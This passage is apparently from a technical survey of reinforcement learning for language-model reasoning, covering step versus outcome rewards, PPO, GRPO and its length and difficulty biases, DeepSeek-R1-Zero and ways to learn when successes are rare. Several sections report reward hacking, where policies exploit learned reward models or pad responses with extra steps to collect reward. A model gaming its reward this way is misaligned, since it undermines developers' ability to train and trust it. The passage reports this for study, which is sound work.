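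The theorem applies only to the total. At the first choice, the advantage also favours B, by 1/2 to 0, so a policy that always took the step with the highest advantage would make the same mistake. Q-values and advantages rank the possible next steps from any one partial solution identically, because they differ by the same amount for every step. The choice between Q-values and advantages therefore matters when step rewards accumulate during training, but not when a search compares next steps from the same partial solution.

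Real step scores are only estimates. If the mean squared error of the estimated advantages is $\varepsilon$ and the optimizer comes within $\delta$ of the best total, the loss in true reward is at most

$$2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon} + \delta,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ measures how much more often some policy could take a step than the data did. For free text, $C$ can be enormous, since every partial solution is a separate state and most never occur in the data. The advantage is therefore a sound target, but this bound offers little assurance about a learned approximation. Theorems about how many samples outcome-based learning needs came from the same work and others in 2025 and 2026.

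Jia and colleagues call the common use of Q-functions as rewards "theoretically incorrect". Their counterexample shows only that this can fail, and Math-Shepherd's rewards did improve accuracy. Math-Shepherd limited its models to 512 tokens and penalized drift from the initial policy, which probably made it hard for the models to collect more reward by adding steps.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed advantages as step rewards and described them as a measure of progress. The advantages come from a separate "prover" policy. If the prover solves the egg problem from any starting point, even after the misreading, or never solves it, every step gets an advantage near zero. A useful prover succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones, and it can be weaker than the policy being trained.

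They trained a model to predict these advantages, so they did not have to sample new continuations each time. Compared with an ORM, the model made search more than 8% more accurate. In reinforcement learning, they added the step rewards to the final-answer reward, which raised accuracy by more than 6% and required five to six times fewer samples. From 2024 onward, other projects sampled continuations during policy training.

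### Judges that learn to find errors from verdicts alone

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) presents TIPS, a method that derives step scores without continuations or probability ratios. A judge gives a verdict on each step and on the outcome, but TIPS rewards it only for the outcome verdict. On ProcessBench, a 4B reasoning model improved from 60.3 to 85.2, and a version without long reasoning improved from 63.8 to 77.7.

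Improved skill at solving math problems does not explain the gain. TIPS left the second model's accuracy unchanged on one of two recent competitions and lowered it on the other. When the researchers instead trained the model to solve problems, it did better on the first of these competitions, but its ProcessBench score fell slightly, to 62.8.

The researchers explain the effect with an inequality from information theory. Let $Z$ be the written check, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, and $E$ the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts writing. If the final verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

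$$I(Z; Y \mid E) \ \ge\ H(D \mid E) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, E).$$

The left side is the information the check contains about the steps beyond what $E$ provides. On the right, $H(D \mid E)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the check, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the error rate, and $H(D \mid Y, E)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely before the check (1 bit), the trained judge errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The check must then contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps.

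A judge can satisfy the inequality without finding the first error. If an answer is right exactly when every step is right, then the statement "the answer is wrong" already gives information about the steps, because it implies that at least one is wrong. The evidence that the judge locates errors comes from the tests. Two annotators with doctoral-level training reviewed its output on 60 ProcessBench solutions and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47 and explained the error accurately in 38 of those 47.

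The inequality indicates when the method should fail, and experiments confirm several of these cases. A judge that can guess the outcome from superficial features does not need to check the steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at judging outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, apparently because it had learned such a shortcut. A version of the same model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks. The researchers suggest stopping when outcome accuracy levels off and the written checks start to get shorter, which can be detected without step labels.

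Most of the gain from training depends on the written check. Training raised the ProcessBench score of the 4B model without long reasoning by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning first, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give its verdicts directly.

The method also works less well when individual steps do not determine the outcome. On tool-use and search tasks, the two 4B judges improved at locating the first error by an average of 2.5 and 5.4 percentage points. An 8B judge improved by 4.5 points overall but got worse on questions that require combining facts from several documents. An agent can fail because it never looked for a necessary piece of evidence, even if every action it took was reasonable, so the judge has no wrong step to find.

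## 2024–2026: Reinforcement learning from one reward at the end

Deriving step scores from final answers requires extra continuations or an extra model. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a language model can learn to reason well without step scores. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, giving the model one reward at the end of each rollout, computed by programs that checked the answer and the format. GRPO is a simplified form of an older algorithm, PPO, and differs from it mainly in how it estimates the expected reward of a rollout.

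### PPO and its value model

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) dates from 2017 and became the usual way to train language models on human preferences. It makes several updates with each batch of rollouts, which saves computation, but after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. PPO keeps track of the change with a ratio for each token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

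where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the rollout. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the objective for a rollout of $T$ tokens as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\Big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big),$$

where $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the token's advantage. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.30 stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.36. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing below 0.24. This keeps one batch from changing the policy too much.

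The advantage estimates come from a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial solution. It resembles the token-level verifier of 2021, except that it keeps learning from the current policy's rollouts. Yang and colleagues describe the usual setting for language models as a single reward at the end and a discount factor of 1, so that a distant reward counts as much as an immediate one. The reward still to come is then $R$ at every position, and the advantage estimate is simply

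$$\hat A_t = R - V(s_t).$$

This estimate is noisy, because $R$ also depends on everything the policy writes after token $t$. Most PPO programs therefore use generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the predicted changes in value from token $t$ onward and gives later changes less weight:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l \big[V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big].$$

Here $V(s_{T+1})$ is the final reward $R$. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $R - V(s_t)$. With $\lambda = 0$, only the first change remains. The table applies both settings to the faulty egg solution, treating each step as one action. It compares an accurate value model with one that has learned nothing about partial solutions and predicts 0.7 at every step.

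| Step | Accurate values, λ = 0 | Accurate values, λ = 1 | Always 0.7, λ = 0 | Always 0.7, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | +0.10 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 2 (misreading) | −0.70 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 4 (wrong answer) | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

Setting $\lambda = 0$ penalizes the misreading if the value estimates are accurate, but with the uninformed value model it penalizes only the last step.

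### How smoothing weakens a distant reward

Open-source PPO programs usually set $\lambda$ to 0.95. The final reward then enters the advantage of a token $n$ positions before the end with weight $0.95^n$, which is 0.60 for 10 tokens, 0.006 for 100, and effectively zero (about $5 \times 10^{-23}$) for 1,000. The remaining weight goes to the value model's predictions, with half of it on the predictions for the next 14 tokens. In a long reasoning trace, the final reward therefore affects the training of early tokens only through the value model.

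*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, explains that a partial trace shows little about how an attempt will end, because a model that writes long traces often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. A partial trace still has a well-defined value, which is its chance of success, but the value model may learn to predict little more than how hard the question is.

The simplest repair is to set $\lambda$ to 1. A baseline that depends only on earlier text leaves the expected update unchanged, so with $\lambda = 1$ a poor value model adds noise but no systematic error. With a smaller $\lambda$, its errors also bias the update. DeepSeek tested PPO with both kinds of setting on MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ but nearly as well with $\lambda = 1$.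 A developer can also bring $\lambda$ closer to 1 as rollouts get longer. Setting $\lambda = 1 - 1/T$ for a rollout of $T$ tokens keeps the final reward's weight at the first token near 0.37 when $T$ is large.

### GRPO and the comparison within a group

Even a well-tuned PPO needs a value model about as large as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it because of this expense, and because a reward on the last token alone makes accurate values at every other token hard to learn. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write a group of $G$ rollouts for each question and compares their rewards:

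$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.43. Each right rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

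Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a correct rollout uses 2,000 tokens on a method that fails before finding one that works, each of those 2,000 tokens also gets +1.73. Later methods assign credit more finely. When all eight rollouts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, a common problem on hard questions.

Let $C_{i,t}$ be PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of rollout $i$, with $\hat A_i$ as the advantage. For each question, GRPO subtracts a penalty from this term and averages the result over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group:

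$$\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G}, \qquad \text{with}\quad L_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{C_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}}{T_i},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$ and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty $D_{i,t}$ discourages drifting from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

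with both probabilities taken for the token $y_{i,t}$. It is zero when the two models agree on the token and positive otherwise. If the policy gives a token probability 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or 0.19. Averaged over tokens that the current policy samples, the first term equals 1 and cancels the last. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

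PPO usually subtracts a similar penalty from the reward at each token. DeepSeek notes that these penalties add up along a rollout and may limit how long responses grow, which is one reason GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty entirely. They argue that it is meant to keep the policy near the text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that an answer checker's accuracy isn't limited to such text. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

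Clipping matters less than one would expect from the formula. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the ratio was 1 when they computed the gradient and clipping had no effect. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of the later model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek made 16 updates per batch and set $\varepsilon$ to 10. A token with a positive advantage could become eleven times as probable before clipping began. Tokens with negative advantages were never clipped, because the lower limit was −9 and a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. DeepSeek reports that a low $\varepsilon$ cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high $\varepsilon$ can make training unstable.

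### Dividing by length

Dividing each rollout's sum by its length changes which responses the policy learns to write. In the example above, each token has a weight of about −0.0012 in a wrong rollout of 500 tokens, but only −0.00012 in one of 5,000 tokens. The update therefore penalises each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. Among right answers, it favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger positive weight.

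Liu and colleagues identified this length bias in 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which divides every rollout by the same constant and no longer divides by the standard deviation. They compared the two methods on a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model with MATH questions and a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped rising. Under Dr. GRPO, they levelled off, and wrong responses on five test sets were much shorter, while accuracy was similar. GRPO's formula had therefore caused some of the growth in response length that people had read as a sign of deeper reasoning.

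PPO's formula does not include this division by response length. But Liu and colleagues found it in the code of all five open-source PPO projects they examined, including two that had reproduced the growth in R1-Zero's response length. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where all sequences have the same length, so the division changes nothing.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect on GRPO, because right and wrong rollouts push the policy in opposite directions about equally. It argues that the problem is more serious in GSPO, a variant that uses one probability ratio for the whole response and clips many more tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong responses were much longer than right ones during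 GRPO training of a 1.7B Qwen3 model. This is consistent with the bias, but hard questions tend to produce longer responses and more mistakes under any method.

*Cliff* (2026) presents a proof that GRPO lengthens responses only if the right rollouts in a group are longer than the wrong ones. The proof appears to sum advantage times length over the group. With two right rollouts of 1,000 tokens and six wrong ones of 600, the sum is about +1,400, which favours longer text. If the wrong ones have 1,400 tokens, it is about −1,400. This calculation gives every token its rollout's full advantage. If the advantage were divided by the rollout's length, the lengths would cancel and the sum would always be zero. The proof therefore seems to describe a different version of the loss from the one that Liu and colleagues criticize, so the proof and their criticism can both be right.

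DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so long and short wrong answers have the same weight per token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces both of GRPO's biases but makes the gradient noisier.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The other division changes how much each question counts. The table shows its effect for groups of eight. The last two columns give the average absolute advantage in the group.

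| Right rollouts | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Average size | Average size without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The division triples the advantages in a group split seven to one but only doubles them in an evenly split group. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, since it raises the relative weight of very easy and very hard questions. The average size of the advantages is still highest in an evenly split group, although in a seven-to-one split the one rollout that differs from the rest has an advantage of 2.65. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes nearly decided questions as having the most weight, which is true of that one rollout but not of the group average.

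There is an exact way to express what the division does in large groups. If $p$ is the chance of success on a question, ordinary training follows the gradient of $p$. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, gives

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

GRPO therefore raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of average accuracy, apart from the effects of clipping. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) credits this result to earlier work and connects it to a transformation that statisticians have long used for proportions. Going from 1% to 2% on one question raises this objective about four times as much as going from 50% to 51% on another. Whether that counts as a bias depends on the goal. A developer who wants the highest average score should avoid the division, but one who cares about progress on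 the hardest questions may prefer it.

Dividing by the standard deviation does more obvious harm when the right answer is itself random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a model estimates the probability of an event, and its reward depends on whether the event happens. Suppose the event happens 90% of the time and the model's estimates vary around 90%. Higher estimates earn slightly more than lower ones when the event happens, and much less when it doesn't. A good scoring rule balances these two effects at 90%, but the division makes them equally large. Since the event happens nine times as often as it fails to, the updates push the estimates towards 100%, making the model overconfident. The paper's analysis finds no bias when the baseline is the mean of the other rollouts and there is no division.

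*REINFORCE++* (2025) proposes normalizing advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group. Using one divisor for all questions changes the size of the update but not the questions' relative weights. Dr. GRPO has no divisor, so its advantages equal those of the leave-one-out method up to the constant factor described earlier, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, also shows. Without both divisions, GRPO is little more than the basic policy gradient with a group average as its baseline.

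| Method | Divides the centred reward by | Divides the sum over tokens by |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | standard deviation of the group | length of the rollout |
| DAPO | standard deviation of the group | total length of the group |
| Dr. GRPO | nothing | a constant |

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The prompt asked the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

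- an accuracy reward, from a program that compared the final answer with a reference or ran code against test cases
- a format reward, for putting the reasoning inside the required tags

Neither part of the reward depends on the content of the reasoning. The format reward stops affecting training once every rollout in a group has the right format, because subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any reward that all the rollouts share.

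At each step the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The penalty for drifting from the reference model had a coefficient of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in DeepSeekMath, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Both choices allowed the model to move far from its starting point.

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Part of the improvement came after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and response length jumped.

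These results show that final-answer rewards are enough to produce large gains, but the starting model also contributed substantially. DeepSeek says that its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions and found that it wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but the responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

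Liu and colleagues also suggest that length bias may partly explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer. This is hard to settle from the published method, because the GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a single unit and, unlike the formula in DeepSeekMath, shows no division by length.

R1-Zero's traces were often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the reward did not discourage this. DeepSeek therefore built its main model, R1, in several stages. It began with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the right language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, only two points above R1-Zero, and 75% on the 2025 exam, which took place after its training.

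### DeepSeek's case against learned rewards

DeepSeek used no learned reward model, ORM or PRM, for reasoning tasks in R1-Zero. It had observed that policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to counter this takes a lot of computation and complicates the system.

DeepSeek also raises three objections to PRMs in particular. The first is that a "step" is hard to define in general reasoning. The implicit rewards of Yuan, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring tokens, but they locate errors poorly. The second is that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labels do not scale. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels score low on ProcessBench, which supports the concern about automatic labels.

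Its last objection, that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking and needs retraining, also applies to a learned ORM. It is therefore an argument for answer checkers over learned models, not for outcome rewards over step rewards. PRIME also shows that a scorer can keep learning from outcome labels alone, so retraining takes fewer resources.

DeepSeek lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts, but gives no figures for them and says its failures do not prove the approach unworkable. It accepts that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but says their benefits in large-scale training were small compared with the computation they required.

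### Outcome and step rewards inside GRPO

A year earlier, DeepSeek's own researchers had found an advantage for step rewards. Shao and colleagues described two versions of GRPO. The outcome version gives all tokens of a rollout one normalized score, as above. In the process version, a PRM scores every step, and the algorithm normalizes each score using the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for the step it belongs to and all later steps:

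$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{j\,:\, e_j \ge t} \tilde r_{i,j},$$

where $e_j$ is the position at which step $j$ ends and $\tilde r_{i,j}$ is its normalized score. A token cannot affect earlier steps, so their scores do not count towards its advantage.

In tests with a 1.3B model on two benchmarks, the process version of GRPO did better than the outcome version. Both beat a simpler method that trains the policy only on its own correct answers. Shao and colleagues present these results as curves without exact figures. Both versions used learned reward models, so the experiment compared a PRM with an ORM, not with an answer checker.

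The sum in the process version can reward extra steps. If every step in a rollout scores 0.5 above average in normalized units, the first token has an advantage of 2 when there are four steps and 4 when there are eight. Accumulating Q-values has the same weakness. It probably did little damage in the main DeepSeekMath training, which limited responses to 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero's limit was up to 64 times higher, which left far more room for padding and may help explain why DeepSeek changed its mind.

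Shao and colleagues also saw reward models become outdated. Training a 7B model for a second round with an updated reward model improved its results significantly. In the main experiment, GRPO had raised the 7B model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

Palandye and colleagues used no learned rewards in their July 2026 study. Their 0.5B model did better on GSM8K when rewarded for matching the steps of a reference solution than when rewarded for the final answer. They also tested mixtures of the two rewards.

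| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Accuracy fell as the weight on steps fell, except that a 10% weight did worse than none. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. The exception could also be due to chance, since they trained each model only once.

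GRPO's normalization also makes these weights misleading. This study used groups of five rollouts. If all five end in wrong answers and match 20%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 60% of the reference steps, a 10% weight shrinks the differences between their rewards to a tenth, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. The advantages are −1.58, 0, 0, 0 and +1.58 for any weight above zero. If the training divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the step reward had its full effect in every group whose answers were all wrong or all right, even with a weight of 10%.

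In the sample of 45 questions, 56% of the untrained model's traces were valid, more than after training on either pure reward. Both pure rewards thus seem to have made the reasoning less sound while making the answers more accurate. Only the mixture with 90% of the weight on steps produced more valid traces than the untrained model, and the difference was about two questions.

Results from such a small model are weak evidence of the size of the gap in larger ones. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found a difference of only 0.6 points between final answers and PRM scores as rewards for a 70B model, though with a different training method. Whether outcome rewards work at all can depend on the starting model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a 7B and a 16B model made no meaningful gains on the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, while models with 32 billion parameters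 or more improved substantially. But Qwen2-Math, a 7B model with specialized mathematical pretraining, reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after similar training, compared with 7.9% for its standard instruction-tuned version.

The step reward's ability to rank attempts that all fail should carry over beyond the small model, and it helps whenever a question is hard for the model in training. But matching steps against a reference works best for school arithmetic, where most solutions calculate the same intermediate numbers.

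### Rewards in current practice

DeepSeek trained R1 with several kinds of reward. The reinforcement-learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all with automatic checks. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. When a fixed program cannot reliably compare a short answer with the reference answer, DeepSeek considers a language model with access to the reference a robust alternative.

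General requests, such as writing tasks, have no reference answer, so DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer training on preference scores led to reward hacking.

By June 2026, algorithms without a value model dominated the field, according to a survey by Yang and colleagues that mentions releases as recent as DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 4. They find that nearly all methods assign credit from the complete final reward instead of from predicted values. They list fixed rules such as answer checks, models trained on preferences, and language models acting as judges as the three sources of that reward. They consider learned value models underexplored, since some researchers expect them to help with long tasks, where a single score covers the most decisions.

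## 2024–2026: Learning when almost every attempt fails

A sparse reward causes a more basic difficulty than credit assignment, because the policy must reach a right answer at least occasionally to learn from it. On hard problems, a lack of successes can stop learning altogether, since a batch in which every rollout earns 0 gives no indication of what would work.

If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the policy gradient for that question is

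$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\ \big|\ y \text{ is right}\big].$$

When success is rare, the factor $p$ usually makes the average update small, even if the algorithm could compute it exactly. In practice, training has to estimate this average from a few rollouts.

### Groups without a signal

In GRPO, a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to the update. A group of $G$ rollouts is informative only if it contains at least one success and one failure, which happens with probability

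$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance of success, $p$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

The formula is symmetric, so a question that the policy solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. For very small $p$, the probability is close to $Gp$. Increasing the group size from 16 to 64 therefore yields about four times as many informative questions, but requires four times as many attempts. A baseline from outside the group doesn't help much either. If it equals the true success rate of 0.001, each failure gets a weight of −0.001 instead of zero.

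A common remedy is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced. The system samples more questions than it needs, discards those whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. The researchers, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, worried mainly about easy questions, because the policy always solves a growing share of questions as training proceeds, which leaves fewer useful ones in each batch. Dynamic sampling raised their 32B model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. This was the largest of five gains over plain GRPO, which scored 30%, but they added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

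The cost is harder to pin down. According to *DAPO*, total training time hardly changed, because the longest responses determine how long generation takes and the run needed fewer updates. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the method needed about three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that published step counts hide this expense, because they count updates and leave out the discarded samples. The expected number of rollouts before one question yields both a success and a failure is

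$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - 1,$$

or about 10 for $p = 0.1$ and 1,000 for $p = 0.001$. Dynamic sampling doesn't pay this price for the hardest questions. It mostly throws them away and fills the batch with easier ones.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection, that filtering amplifies the advantages of wrong answers more than those of right ones. On a hard question, a right rollout almost always shares its group with wrong ones, while a wrong rollout is usually in an all-wrong group, where its advantage is zero. With $p = 0.01$ and groups of 16, removing the all-wrong groups makes the average advantage of a wrong rollout about seven times as large and barely changes that of a right rollout. But the advantages within each remaining group stay the same and still sum to zero, so wrong rollouts gain no weight relative to the right ones in their group.

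An alternative that uses less compute is to stop sampling early. The method in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once it has a correct answer. If every attempt fails, it replaces one with an earlier correct answer to the same question, which helps only if the policy has solved that question before.

### Starting near the end of a known solution

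A developer can make success more likely by shortening the problem. In 2024 Xi and colleagues gave the policy the opening of a correct worked solution and had it write only the rest. In the egg problem, the policy might receive the first two steps, which leave 48 eggs, and only have to divide by 6. They then moved the starting point back until the policy began from the question alone. Research on robotics and games had already used this idea, known as a reverse curriculum.

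Suppose a solution has ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. Starting from the question, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. Given the first nine steps, it succeeds half the time, and once it has mastered the last step, it can start one step earlier with about the same chance of success. The number of stages grows linearly with the length of the solution, whereas the number of attempts needed from the question grows exponentially. The method also makes the error behind a failure easier to locate, because the given steps are known to be right.

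Xi and colleagues chose five or six starting points per solution. Moving through them in order brought only a small gain, and accuracy dropped sharply at each change of stage, possibly because the policy had overfitted to short completions. Their final method, R³, trains on all the starting points together. These are the results for Llama2-7B:

| Training | GSM8K | Average of eight reasoning tasks |
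|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.6% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.7% | 61.5% |
| Reverse curriculum in stages | 47.7% | 62.8% |
| R³, all starting points mixed | 50.5% | 65.6% |

R³ beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.2 points across three models that solved GSM8K by writing programs. The researchers report the best result from up to 50 training epochs, which probably inflates the scores of all the reinforcement-learning methods. The gain on GSM8K also depended on the partial reward for wrong but numeric answers. Without that reward, R³ reached 44.6%, no better than the reported score for ordinary reinforcement learning.

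These experiments did not test the method where success is rare. All the models had first learned from worked solutions, and Llama2-7B could solve two fifths of GSM8K before reinforcement learning began. This may be why removing the easiest starting points did little harm, while removing the hardest ones clearly lowered accuracy. The method also needs more supervision than final answers alone, because every training problem must come with a correct written solution.

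### A proof that easy examples can be essential

On easier problems, a model can reach a reward in fewer steps, without needing worked solutions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analysed this mathematically with an artificial task. The input lists the links of two separate chains, each with $n$ points, and names one point as the start. The model has to find the last point of the chain that contains the start. It may write other points along the way, but the reward depends only on which endpoint it reaches.

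The researchers proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of this task in a single step. A single layer is enough if the model can write out one point after another. However, the model can earn nearly the full reward even if it wanders back and forth along the right chain for thousands of steps, because the reward ignores length.

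What the model learns depends on how far from the end the training examples start. Suppose a share $c$ of them start within a fixed number of steps of the end. After a training time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, the model moves one link forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every step, even when it starts farther from the end than in any training example. If instead every example requires at least a fixed fraction of $n$ steps, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

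A model can fail to learn this task even when many of its attempts earn the reward. There are only two endpoints, so an aimless attempt is right about half the time, and most groups would contain both successes and failures. Successes that come from following the chain are rare. The proof relies on jumps that change the distance to the end by two or more, after which the model is equally likely to finish on either chain. If each step has a 5% chance of such a jump, the model avoids one for 3 steps 86% of the time, but for 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. On long examples the reward is therefore almost unrelated to how the model moves, and a group can pass the test for an informative group while carrying almost no information. More rollouts would not help, because the theorem already assumes exact average gradients.

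The proof covers a one-layer model with simplified attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate tokens to each other. It also assumes a slight initial preference for moving forward, and its positive result excludes examples of intermediate difficulty. In simulations, Ran-Milo and colleagues saw the same behaviour after relaxing most of these conditions.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations in which variables depend on one another, with rewards only for the final answer and its format. Training on problems of complexity 15 alone gave 52.9% accuracy at that level. An even mixture of complexities 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture of 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although it contained no problems as hard as those in the test. Another model, pretrained on worked solutions to simpler problems, reached 43.2% at complexity 20 after training on the hardest problems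 alone and 84.8% after training on a mixture.

The mixtures are also more varied, which could have helped. Easy examples still improved accuracy substantially when the researchers fixed the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training. Training on very easy problems alone failed, which the theorem does not predict.

An easy example in the chain task is a long chain with its start near the end. It resembles a starting point in a reverse curriculum but requires only a final answer. Such examples are easy to generate for chains and equation systems, but for competition mathematics, a developer has to find easier problems that use the same kinds of steps.

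### Does training add ability?

Every method so far increases how often the policy produces successes it can already produce. Researchers disagree about whether this can amount to a new ability. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A problem with success rate $p$ contributes $1-(1-p)^k$. With $k = 1$, pass@k measures reliability, and with large $k$ it measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

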